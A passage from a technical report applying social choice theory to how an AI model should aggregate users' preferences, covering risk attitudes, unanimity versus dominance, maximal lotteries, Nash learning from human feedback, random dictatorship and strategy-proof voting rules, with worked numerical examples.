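Harsanyi had offered another argument for averaging in 1953. An observer who has an equal chance of being any member of staff, and who maximises expected utility, would choose by the averages in the table. Mongin and Pivato mention Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that assuming the observer maximises expected utility gives them a particular attitude to risk, although such attitudes are subjective. By this report's own calculation, an observer who instead applied the cautious w to their uncertainty about which user they are would value A at 0.434, B at 0.425 and C at 0.423. A's lead over B would be more than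 thirty times as large as it is with the averages.

### When users want different answers

Averaging works because everybody agrees which cards are the lucky ones. Users don't even need to share utilities, as long as they put the outcomes in the same order. In that case, if one configuration's result is collectively worse than another's however the draw turns out, every user also finds it worse, so the sum of their valuations is lower. Adding valuations therefore satisfies both unanimity and dominance. (This extension is original to the report.)

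Many disagreements are about how to rank the outputs. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant. One wants brief answers and the other detailed ones, and each gives their favourite style a utility of 1 and the other style 0. The developer can offer medium-length answers as a compromise, or a configuration that picks one of the two styles by coin toss. A hopeful user values the coin toss at w(0.5) = 0.75, a cautious user at 0.25 and an expected-utility maximiser at 0.50.

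| First user, second user | Coin toss | Compromise | Both prefer | Total after the toss | Total for the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful, expected utility | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.45 | Coin toss | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Cautious, expected utility | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.55 | Compromise | 1.00 | 0.85 |

In the first row, unanimity requires the coin toss. But either result of the toss gives one user 1 and the other 0, for a total of 1, which is less than the compromise's 1.15, so dominance requires the compromise. In the second row, both users want the compromise, but each result of the toss has a higher total, so the mirror image of the dominance condition requires the toss.

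Both conflicts remain if the first user's weight is anywhere between 44% and 60%, so the weights don't have to be equal. The users don't need different attitudes to risk either. Two hopeful users who each value the compromise at 0.70 both prefer the toss, even though the compromise gives them a total of 1.40. Each gives extra weight to the result they would enjoy, but they would enjoy different results, and only one can happen.

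### Why another way of totalling doesn't help

Replacing the sum of the two users' utilities with another smooth function that rises with both does not remove the conflict. The following proof, which is original to this report, assumes that the developer can make small changes to each user's utility separately.

Near the compromise, the group's function implies a rate of exchange s, meaning that the group is almost indifferent if the first user gains a small amount δ and the second loses sδ. If a coin toss produces this change on heads and the opposite change on tails, each result is about as good for the group as the compromise. If both users are hopeful, each gives a weight of 0.75 to the side of the coin that favours them, so the first gains 0.75δ − 0.25δ = 0.5δ in value and the second gains 0.5sδ. The developer can now reduce both utilities on each side of the coin by an amount small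 enough that both users still prefer the toss. When δ is small, this reduction outweighs the approximation error and makes each result worse for the group than the compromise, so unanimity and dominance conflict again.

If the second user maximises expected utility, they break even at first. The developer then transfers part of the first user's gain to the second at the rate s, whichever way the coin lands, and the rest of the proof is the same. With cautious users the conflict is reversed, and both reject a toss even though either result would be better for the group.

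A different example is needed when one user is hopeful and the other cautious, because the hopeful user's gain and the cautious user's loss cancel out. It uses a slightly stronger form of dominance, which compares two lotteries result by result. Suppose one configuration gives an answer worth 0.80 to both users on heads and 0.20 to both on tails. A second gives answers worth 0.88 on heads and 0.08 on tails to the hopeful user, and 0.68 and 0.28 to the cautious user. The second configuration has a lower total across the two users on both heads (1.56 against 1.60) and tails (0.36 against 0.40). Yet both users prefer it, since the hopeful user values it at 0.68 against 0.65 and the cautious user at 0.38 against 0.35. The same construction works for any smooth collective function if the first configuration's two results are close enough together.

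For coin tosses, then, the two conditions are compatible only if every user has w(0.5) = 0.5. Inverse-S users meet this requirement, but the conditions still conflict when there are three equally likely results, which these users weight at about 41%, 19% and 41% from best to worst. Suppose configuration A gives the first user 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 in the three cases and the second user 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20. Configuration B gives the first user 0.89, 0.39 and 0.19 and the second user 0.39, 0.89 and 0.19. B's total is 0.02 lower than A's in every case, but both users value B at 0.51 and A at 0.50.

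### Theorems for known chances

Economists have proved several general theorems about this conflict. Some assume that everybody knows the chances, as in the running example, while others allow users to have their own beliefs about them.

When the chances are known, *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin, 2004) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for unanimity to hold both before and after the uncertainty is resolved. Expected utility meets these conditions, and so do some versions of prospect theory and of anticipated utility (Quiggin's original name for rank-dependent utility), so the conflict doesn't affect every departure from expected utility. But when the developer compares totals and users want different answers, the conflict arises for all three curves in the running example.

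A collective ranking that departs from expected utility is also hard to justify if the users themselves maximise it. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) reports Marc Fleurbaey's 2009 result that if users maximise expected utility, a collective ranking that respects both unanimity and dominance must do so too. A developer therefore can't make the group cautious on behalf of risk-neutral users without violating unanimity or dominance.

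McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove theorems for cases where the probabilities are known. The theorems use a single ordering for all comparisons, both within a person's life and between people. This ordering can depart from expected utility, but it applies the same attitude to risk to everyone, so it can't represent a team with both cautious and hopeful members.

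### Theorems for unknown chances

When nobody knows how likely a model is to be right about a new law, theorists describe a configuration by the result it would give in each state of the world. Each user can have their own beliefs about how likely each state is.

Harsanyi's theorem fails in this setting even for people who maximise expected utility. Mongin and Pivato consider two users with different utilities who agree on at least one strict preference. If both users and the group maximise expected utility, and the group respects unanimity, the two users must have identical beliefs.

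An example with two users and two states shows why. The weighted sum of the users' expected utilities has four terms, one for each user in each state, but the group's expected utility has only two, one for each state. The sums can be equal for every configuration if the users have the same beliefs, because the group can then add up the utilities in each state and apply the shared probabilities. They can also be equal if the users have the same utilities, because the group can then average the beliefs, as it averaged w above. When both beliefs and utilities differ, the four terms can't be reduced to two unless one user has a weight of zero.

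Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed in 2006 that relaxing expected utility doesn't remove the conflict. According to Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud's *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007), Chambers and Hayashi proved that unanimity is incompatible with two other conditions on the group. The first is that replacing a worse result with a better one in some event always improves the whole, whatever happens in other events. The second is that the group's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Zuber notes that this result applies when users have different beliefs.

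Gajdos and colleagues prove an impossibility that applies even when users have the same attitude to uncertainty. They assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Users and the group must also satisfy the independence axiom on a common set of options, typically those with known chances, and mixing one of these options into two bets must never reverse the preference between them. If two bets differ only in their prize when an event happens, changing the prize they share when it doesn't happen must not reverse the preference between them. For each user, the common set must also contain two options between which only that user has a preference.

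Unanimity then requires the collective valuation of bets on the event to be a weighted sum of the users' valuations. Two or more users can have positive weights only if all of those users are neutral about the uncertainty. Otherwise, the group has to adopt a single user's preferences.

The proof relies on a measure of how much somebody likes or dislikes a bet. Given two options, f and g, one bet gives f if the event happens and g if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. The measure is the sum of the values of the two bets minus the sum of the values of f and g. For the users that Gajdos and colleagues study, it equals a constant k multiplied by the difference in value between f and g. In the coin-toss example, k would be 0.5 for a hopeful user, −0.5 for a cautious one and 0 for an expected-utility maximiser.

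Gajdos and colleagues first use the options that only one user cares about to show that everyone with a positive weight has the same k as the group. They then choose f and g so that two users disagree about them but the group is indifferent. The group's difference in value is therefore zero, and so is k times that difference. But the group's valuation is also the weighted sum of the users' valuations, and each user contributes k times a positive difference to that sum. These contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to zero only if k is zero.

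An example from Gajdos et al. shows the conflict when people judge only by the worst case. Suppose the assistant gives a brief answer in one state and a detailed answer in the other, and the users are the two colleagues who each like only one style. Both value this configuration at 0, so the weighted sum of their valuations is 0. But if the group also judged only by the worst case, it would have to value the configuration above 0, because in each state one of the colleagues gets what they want.

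Zuber's theorem covers a wider range of attitudes to unknown chances. Users and the group must have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, respect dominance state by state, and maximise expected utility whenever the chances are known. Each user must again have a pair of lotteries that only they care about. Under the stronger unanimity condition, such a collective ranking is possible only if every user maximises expected utility with the same beliefs. Cautious and hopeful users don't maximise expected utility even when they know the chances, so neither Zuber's theorem nor that of Gajdos and colleagues applies to them, but the coin-toss proof above does.

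### Which agreements should count

Simon Blessenohl brought the conflict to philosophers' attention in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020). Someone who chooses for people with different attitudes to risk must sometimes pick either an option nobody prefers or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes to resolve the dilemma by considering the complaints individuals could make about the decision. In the first coin-toss example, the colleague who loses would have been better off with the compromise, but their complaint is weaker if they knew the odds and wanted the toss.

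Many economists would discount the users' agreement. Mongin and Pivato call an agreement "spurious unanimity" if people reach it for conflicting reasons. For example, two people may both support a policy because each thinks the outcome that favours them is more likely. At least one of them is wrong about the chances, so their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is good.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler therefore proposed in 2004 that unanimity should count only for options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If users maximise expected utility, the group can then add up their utilities and average their beliefs. But averaging can throw away evidence. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, three possible states have probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third state is false, and another learns that the first is false. Together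 they know that the second state is true, but averaging their updated beliefs gives it a probability of only about 4%. A developer whose users have learned about the assistant from different experiences should therefore pool the evidence before asking for preferences.

This restriction doesn't help with the coin toss, because the two colleagues agree that the chance is 50% but disagree about which result is better. Zuber reports that Danan and colleagues responded to similar cases by counting unanimity only when people also agree about how good the outcomes are. This common-taste condition also works for rank-dependent users, by an argument original to this report. The developer adds up the users' utilities for each possible result, then applies the average of their weighting functions to the totals. This method satisfies dominance because it applies rank-dependent utility to the totals.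 When all users have the same utilities, it is equivalent to averaging their valuations, so it respects their unanimous preferences.

In the first coin-toss example, this method chooses the compromise against both colleagues' wishes. That choice is easier to defend if their agreement rests on a mistake. But if a hopeful user knows the odds and willingly accepts the risk, a developer who believes such attitudes to risk deserve respect has little reason to call the agreement spurious.

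### Recent ways of weakening the conditions

Some recent work lets users or the group leave certain comparisons undecided. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) studies people who don't know the chances but regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others. Even if the group may have incomplete and intransitive preferences, the usual unanimity condition forces it to ignore somebody unless there is one distribution that everybody considers most plausible. A slight difference in their most plausible beliefs is enough to cause the problem.

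*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies a condition, Pareto*, under which the group also respects people's doubts. If nobody considers one option at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a reform and think the chance of some event is anywhere from 20% to 80%. The reform gives Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. At a chance of 80%, Ann expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and Bob expects the same gain at 20%. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, and under Pareto* the group can't say so either, although with the reform they lose a total of 40 whether or not the event happens.

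Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto*, the group can consider more than one person's tastes only if everyone whose tastes count has the same single, precise belief. They avoid this result by applying Pareto* only where tastes agree. For every combination of the members' beliefs, the group's set of beliefs must then include some average of that combination, so the group can't discard a view just because it makes the decision awkward.

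The consequences are milder when the chances are known. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), people are unsure of their own utilities, so each has a set of possible utility functions and prefers a lottery only if all of them favour it. Pareto* then holds if and only if, for every choice of one function per person, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions. Nobody has to be a dictator, but every function in the sets is an expected-utility function.

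The same paper studies an even weaker condition called Non-Reversal. If everybody prefers one lottery to another, the group must not rank the second at least as high as the first, but it may leave the two unranked. This condition still conflicts with dominance in the colleagues' case. Both colleagues prefer the coin toss to the compromise, so Non-Reversal forbids the group from ranking the compromise at least as high as the coin toss, while dominance requires the group to rank it higher.

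### Changing how the group values certain answers

The developer could instead let attitudes to risk affect the value of answers that involve no risk. Each user's score for the compromise would be its probability equivalent, the chance of getting their favourite style that they find equally good. For the hopeful user who values the compromise at 0.70, this chance is 45%, the same as for the expected-utility maximiser. The compromise's total falls from 1.15 to 0.90, below the coin toss's 1.00, so the totals now agree with both users, who prefer the coin toss. In the other example, the compromise's total rises from 0.85 to 1.10, which again agrees with both users.

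But this score is still a smooth function of utilities that rises with each of them, so the earlier proof applies and the conflict still arises for other lotteries. The method also makes the ranking of two certain answers depend on how users feel about risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) shows that this difficulty exists even when assessing one person's well-being, because no criterion can be rational, respect the person's preferences and assess riskless situations independently of their attitude to risk.

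### Imposing expected utility on the group

A developer could instead decide how good each result is for the group and choose the configuration with the highest expected value for the group. This guarantees dominance and can account for inequality by giving more weight to users who do badly. *Assessing risky social situations* explains that such an approach has to relax unanimity. Supporters of the approach argue that people's own valuations of a risk don't reflect the inequality that will exist once the result is known.

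But imposing expected utility can override unanimous preferences even when dominance doesn't require it. Suppose a team consists only of cautious and inverse-S users who share the same utilities and all prefer A to B. Expected utility ranks B first, although averaging the users' weighting functions would respect their preference without violating dominance. To justify overruling a team that agrees on the value of every outcome, the developer needs one of the earlier arguments for correcting probability weighting.

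The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Mongin and Pivato describe an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that an outcome in one description is a lottery in a more detailed one. For example, a partly useful answer might solve the user's problem or send them in the wrong direction, depending on what they do next. The group's preferred option may change each time it describes the outcomes in more detail.

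### Giving up dominance

A developer who wants to respect every unanimous preference can add up the users' valuations of whole lotteries. In the first example, the coin toss then scores 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, and the compromise scores 1.15. Gajdos and colleagues prove that such a weighted sum is always possible in their setting if the group is freed from the condition about changing what a bet pays when an event doesn't happen. But the group can then no longer reason from what it would prefer in each state to what it should choose now.

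For the two colleagues, this means choosing the toss and regretting it whichever way it lands. If the hopeful user loses the toss, switching to the compromise raises their valuation by 0.70 and lowers the other user's by 0.55. If the expected-utility maximiser loses the toss, switching raises their valuation by 0.45 and lowers the hopeful user's by 0.30. The total rises by 0.15 either way. If the compromise remains available after the toss, a developer who maximises the total will always switch to it, and the colleagues will never get the gamble they both wanted. To give them that gamble, the developer has to commit in advance to accepting the result.

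Other objections to dominance don't depend on unusual attitudes to risk. The economist Peter Diamond compared giving a benefit to one person for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. If the group treats the two people alike, every result is equally good, so dominance ranks the two options equally. Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. If drawing lots is better, it should still be worth doing when it causes a small loss, such as torn wrapping paper. The mother would then choose an option that leaves the family slightly worse off, whoever wins, than giving the present directly to one of the children.

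## Choosing at random and keeping reports truthful

Machina's mother draws lots because she has no good reason to choose either child. A company whose votes over A, B and C form a cycle could also draw lots. It would need a rule for setting each option's chance, preferably one that doesn't reward staff for lying about what they want.

### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of configuration X over configuration Y is the percentage of users who prefer X minus the percentage who prefer Y. In the company with 40% cautious, 35% hopeful and 25% inverse-S staff, A has a margin of 30 points over B, B has 50 over C, and C has 20 over A.

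Imagine a game in which two players each secretly choose a configuration, and the loser pays the winner the margin between the two. This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, so a predictable player will lose. A maximal lottery is a random choice that does not lose on average, whatever the other player does. If a, b and c are the chances of A, B and C, this requires

20c ≥ 30b against A, 30a ≥ 50c against B, and 50b ≥ 20a against C.

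Together these give a ≥ 5c/3 ≥ 5b/2 ≥ a, so all the terms must be equal. Since the chances add up to one, A gets 50%, B gets 20% and C gets 30%. Each configuration's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a maximal lottery always exists and that a computer can find one quickly. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, so the rule randomises only when there is no such winner. They also prove that this is the only rule that meets two consistency conditions. First, if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they vote together. Second, adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others.

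The second property helps with near-copies. If the developer adds D, which everybody ranks directly above A, D gets A's 50% chance and A's drops to zero, while B and C keep their 20% and 30%. Under the Borda count, the same addition changed the winner. But Halpern and colleagues warn that nearly identical answers can sometimes change a maximal lottery, no matter how small the difference between them.

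A maximal lottery can also lose a direct vote. If users vote between the 50/20/30 mixture and C, each values the mixture as a whole, and C wins by 60 to 40 because hopeful and inverse-S users both value C more. Zeckhauser's argument implies that every such mixture loses to some alternative. In the game, the mixture's average margin against C is zero, because the game draws a configuration before counting the votes. Brandl and colleagues point out that Zeckhauser's cycles disappear if one compares lotteries by their average margins.

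### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery without collecting full rankings. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer trains a model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another. The AI system then competes against versions of itself. The aim is to find the system π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

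maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery if a tie counts as half a win for each side. Forced-choice data also work if indifferent people choose at random.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the match is exact for a single request with a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. In practice, developers include such a penalty, which changes the chances. In a calculation made for this report, with a reference model that uses A, B and C equally often and a penalty weight of 0.1, the chances are about 44% for A, 32% for B and 24% for C, so B is now more likely than C.

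*Jackpot!* tested the method on three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One learned by Nash-style self-play, another learned by standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the third was the reward model for the standard method. The data were 2,048 artificial comparisons between the colours red, green and blue.

With the five voters from the earlier colour example, the standard method chose red almost every time, while self-play chose blue, the majority's favourite. When green was removed, the standard method switched to blue and self-play still chose blue. When the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the probability. The standard method settled on one colour, green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it.

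*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) starts from a process that Brandl and Brandt published in 2024. An urn holds many balls, each labelled with an option. Somebody repeatedly draws two balls, asks a random user which option is better, relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both back. Occasionally a ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. Over time, the average contents of the urn approach a maximal lottery. Heymann replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes information about the user as input, so different kinds of user can get different lotteries.

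Heymann tested this on simulated users, represented as points on a plane, who preferred whichever option was nearest. The method won 50% of comparisons against exactly computed maximal lotteries, which is the best possible result, and between 62% and 78% against Borda winners. When the majorities formed a cycle, the contents of the urn kept oscillating and only their average converged, so Heymann trains a second network to reproduce the average. Without this step, the company's assistant could drift from A to C to B and back, as it did under repeated majority votes.

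Both experiments used invented preferences over a few simple options, so they show that the algorithms find the right lottery but don't show that people would like the result. To reach the 50/20/30 lottery, the developer would also have to ask people to compare whole configurations instead of finished answers.

Maximal lotteries also have a weak welfare guarantee. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with differences in utility multiplied by η. Halpern and colleagues report that, when η is large, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves. No rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better guarantee. With η = 10, as in the earlier examples of noisy feedback, a maximal lottery could achieve as little as a fifth of the best possible average utility.

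### How users value a draw

Choosing at random between configurations is itself a lottery, so users' attitudes to risk affect how much they like it. The 50/20/30 mixture gives a misleading answer 8.9% of the time, no answer 42.0%, a partly useful answer 39.5% and a complete answer 9.6%. The table compares the mixture's value with the average value of A, B and C under the same weights. These calculations are original to this report.

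| Users | Value of the mixture | Average value of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.360 | 0.362 |
| Hopeful | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Inverse-S | 0.5020 | 0.5017 |
| Expected utility | 0.499 | 0.499 |

Cautious users lose from mixing because they square each cumulative chance, and the square of an average is lower than the average of the squares. Hopeful users gain exactly as much. The effect is small because the three configurations are similar. It roughly triples if users first value each configuration and then weight the draw between those values. In that case, cautious users value the mixture at 0.356 and hopeful users value it at 0.642.

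Brandl and colleagues accept that risk-averse voters may reject a one-time draw. They recommend maximal lotteries for frequent decisions, such as where coworkers should have lunch. The company could make a new draw for every request. Over 1,000 independent requests, w would hardly matter, whereas a single draw for the whole year would commit everybody to one configuration.

Mixing matters much more when users want different answers. Suppose the staff are all cautious users, split into two equal camps. Each camp gives its favourite style of answer a utility of 1 and the other camp's favourite 0, and both give a compromise 0.40. If the company draws one user at random and adopts that user's favourite, everybody has a 50% chance of getting their own favourite. A cautious user values this at 0.5² = 0.25, so all the staff prefer the compromise. If they all maximised expected utility, they would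 value the draw at 0.50 and prefer it to the compromise.

The company can't tell these two cases apart from the rankings, because each camp ranks the compromise second in both. Maximal lotteries don't help either. Every majority vote is a tie, so the coin toss, the compromise and any other mixture all qualify. If one camp grows to 51%, its favourite gets a probability of 1.

### Random dictatorship

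Random dictatorship adopts the favourite of a randomly drawn user. In the company with three types of staff, it would choose A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. Its great advantage is that users have no reason to lie, because a user's ballot matters only if the company draws it, and then they get whatever they named.

Maximal lotteries lack this advantage. Suppose the company has 100 employees. One hopeful user's true ranking is B, C, A, but they submit the inverse-S ranking C, A, B. A's margin over B rises from 30 to 32, and B's margin over C falls from 50 to 48. The lottery changes to 48% A, 20% B and 32% C, which moves two percentage points from the user's last choice to their second. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives a five-voter example of a similar manipulation, in which one false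 ballot moves 40 points.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studies rules that turn voters' strict rankings of a finite list of options into a lottery over those options. He assumes that voters compare lotteries by expected utility. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain from submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities underlie their true ranking. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of schemes in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win.

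Gibbard's proof begins with a voter swapping two neighbouring options on their ballot. Under a strategy-proof rule, the swap can change only those two options' chances of being chosen, and it can't reduce the chance of the one that moves up. If swapping the top two options changed their combined chance, a voter who valued both at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0 would submit whichever order gave the higher combined chance, whether or not it was their true order. Gibbard uses these restrictions to separate each voter's influence from the influence of votes between pairs of options.

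One rule based on pairs is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the company, this gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. But if the developer adds D, the draw will pair A with B one time in six, and A will win although everyone prefers D to A. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with the corollary that, when there are at least three options, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules under which an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. In a random dictatorship, the voters' chances of being drawn can be unequal, but they can't depend on the ballots.

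Another corollary explains the trouble with the two camps. A strategy-proof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone prefers a different one must make one fixed person dictator. Gibbard's proof uses a compromise like the one above. Suppose one voter's ballot is drawn with probability q, and all the others share a favourite. Everyone then prefers a compromise to the draw if the first voter values it above q and the others value it above 1 − q.

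With rank-dependent voters, the thresholds become w(q) and w(1 − q), according to a calculation made for this report. For two equal camps, expected-utility maximisers prefer the compromise to the random draw if it is worth more than 0.50 to them. The threshold is 0.25 for cautious users and 0.75 for hopeful users. When users are cautious, random dictatorship therefore more often misses a compromise that both camps would prefer.

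### Gibbard's theorem with weighted probabilities

Gibbard's main result also covers rank-dependent users when the options are certain outcomes. The argument is original to this report. One lottery is at least as good as another for every set of utilities that fits a ranking only if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of the ranking. If its chance is lower at some level, a user who cares almost entirely about reaching that level will prefer the other lottery. The same is true for any strictly increasing weighting function w, because w preserves the order of the chances. So a rule is strategy-proof for rank-dependent users exactly when it is strategy-proof for expected-utility maximisers.

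However, even random dictatorship can reward a lie if the options are themselves risky. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant that can either decline to answer or guess, with a 60% chance of being right. One colleague wants it always to decline. The other, like the cautious user who couldn't stick to a rule about guessing, values the guess at 0.36, declining at 0.333, and a 50% chance of each at only 0.273.

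If the cautious colleague honestly asks for guessing, a coin toss decides between the two policies, and they value the coin toss least of all the options. If they falsely ask for no guessing, both colleagues name the same policy, and the value to the cautious colleague rises to 0.333. Lying helps them because they like the guess by itself but not combined with the coin toss.

A user who values the two policies first and then weights the coin toss has no reason to lie. This user values honesty at 0.333 + 0.25 × 0.027 = 0.340. In the company's choice between A, B and C, no employee gains from naming a false favourite under either way of evaluating the chances, if each has only a small chance of being drawn. So whether people can gain by lying depends on how different the options are and on how people think about two stages of chance.

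### Asking for more than a ranking

Rankings don't show how much people like a compromise, but it does not help the company to ask for utilities instead. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that if voters maximise expected utility and report their utilities, random dictatorship is still the only strategy-proof rule that adopts an option whenever everybody likes it best. Random dictatorship uses the utilities only to identify each voter's favourite.

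A sound proof of the result took some time to appear in print. Dutta, Peters and Sen published a new proof in 2007 that assumes people notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds some minimum size. John Hegeman then found that one step swapped two limits without justification, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) supplied a different argument for that step in an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*.

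Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove a related theorem that applies even if the developer knows that some preferences will never occur. Any strategy-proof rule based on utilities that meets a continuity condition can use only the rankings. A company that wants to respond to how strongly people feel must therefore accept either some lying or some abrupt changes in the outcome.

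Allowing ties on the ballot makes little difference. Gibbard's example is a serial dictatorship, in which one person narrows the options to their favourites and a second person chooses among them. This is strategy-proof but falls outside his theorem, because the outcome can depend on two ballots. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports that the only reasonable strategy-proof rules for voters with ties are weak random dictatorships, in which a randomly drawn voter still gets one of their favourites.

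### Other assumptions about voters

One way to weaken Gibbard's requirement is to assume, as Brandl and Brandt's domain theorem does, that voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the option they like better. Under this assumption, Brandt and colleagues find that no strategy-proof rule always chooses the majority winner when there is one, if there are at least four options and an odd number of voters no smaller than five. They also find that, except in a few small electorates, no strategy-proof rule can both treat all voters and options equally and avoid every lottery that voters would agree to replace.

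With three options, both become possible. When no votes are tied, the rule chooses the majority winner if there is one and otherwise chooses each option with probability one third.

This rule fails to keep cautious users truthful, as a further calculation for this report shows. Suppose a team has one cautious, one hopeful and one inverse-S member. Their honest rankings form a cycle, so the rule picks A, B and C with probability one third each. The cautious member values this mixture at 0.357. If that member moves B above A on their ballot, B beats both other configurations by two votes to one, and the rule picks B, which they value at 0.3590. They gain by lying only because they value the mixture at less than the average of its parts. That average is 0.3593, so someone who valued the mixture at the average would narrowly prefer to be honest.

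Strategy-proofness is easier to achieve if the group always has a majority winner. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, shows that choosing this winner is strategy-proof when the number of voters is odd. The only other strategy-proof rules that leave every option able to win are random dictatorships and mixtures of random dictatorships with the majority-winner rule. If the allowed combinations of rankings are expanded in a sufficiently connected way to include majority cycles, random dictatorships are the only rules that meet both conditions.

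The most recent paper, *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026), studies rules that choose a shortlist and leave the final decision to a later stage. It assumes that voters judge a shortlist by its expected utility. Among rules that choose a shortlist with certainty when everyone likes it best, only random dictatorships are strategy-proof if voters can have their own beliefs about which shortlisted option will finally be chosen.

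When voters consider every option on the shortlist equally likely to survive, the rule can also draw two people and shortlist each one's favourite. Karmokar and colleagues prove that only mixtures of these schemes are strategy-proof with up to three voters, or with at least four options. With exactly three options and at least four voters, they find other strategy-proof rules. These results assume that voters maximise expected utility, so a company with cautious staff can't rely on them.

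### Exaggerating one's attitude to risk

A company that averages its users' weighting functions invites a different kind of lie. Suppose the staff belong to the family w(p) = p + θp(1 − p) from the earlier discussion of the median user, and each person reports their own θ. A lower θ means more caution, and users prefer A to B when θ is below −0.318. The company averages the reports and chooses the configuration that a user with the average θ would want. (This example and the proofs about it are original to the report.)

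Three colleagues have true values of −0.5, 0 and 0. If all three report honestly, the average is −0.167 and the company chooses B. But the first colleague slightly prefers A, valuing it at 0.437 and B at 0.433. If that colleague reports −1 instead, the average falls to −0.333 and the company chooses A. Any report below about −0.955 would have the same effect.

The other two colleagues can exaggerate too. If one of them reports 0.1 instead of 0, the average rises to −0.3 and B wins again. When everybody expects this, people who prefer A will report −1 and people who prefer B will report 1. In a large company, this amounts to a vote that A wins only if about 66% or more of the staff prefer it, because the average must fall below −0.318. The reports then no longer measure attitudes to risk, although the company believes they do.

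Estimating θ from choices between lotteries may not avoid this, because a user who knows how the developer will use the estimate can turn down gambles they would really accept. Consistency checks would not catch someone who answered every question as a user with θ = −1 would.

### Taking the median report

The company can remove the incentive by using the median report instead of the average. With true values of −0.5, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and the company chooses B. If the first colleague reports −1, the median is still 0.

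This works in general because users can't bring the median closer to their true θ by misreporting it. If a user's true θ is below the median, any other report below the median leaves the median unchanged. The user can move the median only by reporting a value above it, which moves the median further from their true θ.

This can't help them. In this family, the difference in value between any two configurations changes linearly with θ. If the median moves up and the choice switches from X to Y, Y's value relative to X increases with θ. A user at the old median likes X at least as much as Y, so anyone with a lower θ does too. The same argument in reverse covers users above the median.

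Groups can't gain by misreporting either. If everyone in a group would benefit from a higher median, their true values must all be above the current median. Their truthful reports are therefore already above it, and raising them has no effect.

Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, prove both results for single-crossing rankings in general. They also show that people can gain by misreporting if the company asks each person to name a favourite configuration, arranges the configurations in order and takes the median. With three options in the order X, Y, Z, one voter names Y, another names Z, and a third has the ranking X, Z, Y. If the third voter honestly names X, the median is Y, their last choice. If they name Z instead, the median is Z, their second choice.

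Asking for θ avoids this problem, because the company works out the choice from the median person's preferences. Saporiti and Tohmé suggest two other solutions. The company could accept only options that are somebody's true favourite, or the staff could elect a representative to choose.

The protection against misreporting depends on several details. With an even number of users, the company must decide in advance which of the two middle reports to use, such as the lower one. If it averages them, users can again gain by exaggerating. For example, two colleagues with true values of −0.5 and 0 would get B if both reported truthfully, but the first could get A by reporting −1. The reports must also not affect anything else users care about. If the company used the same θ to set people's personal assistants, for example, some might misreport it to get the assistant they want.

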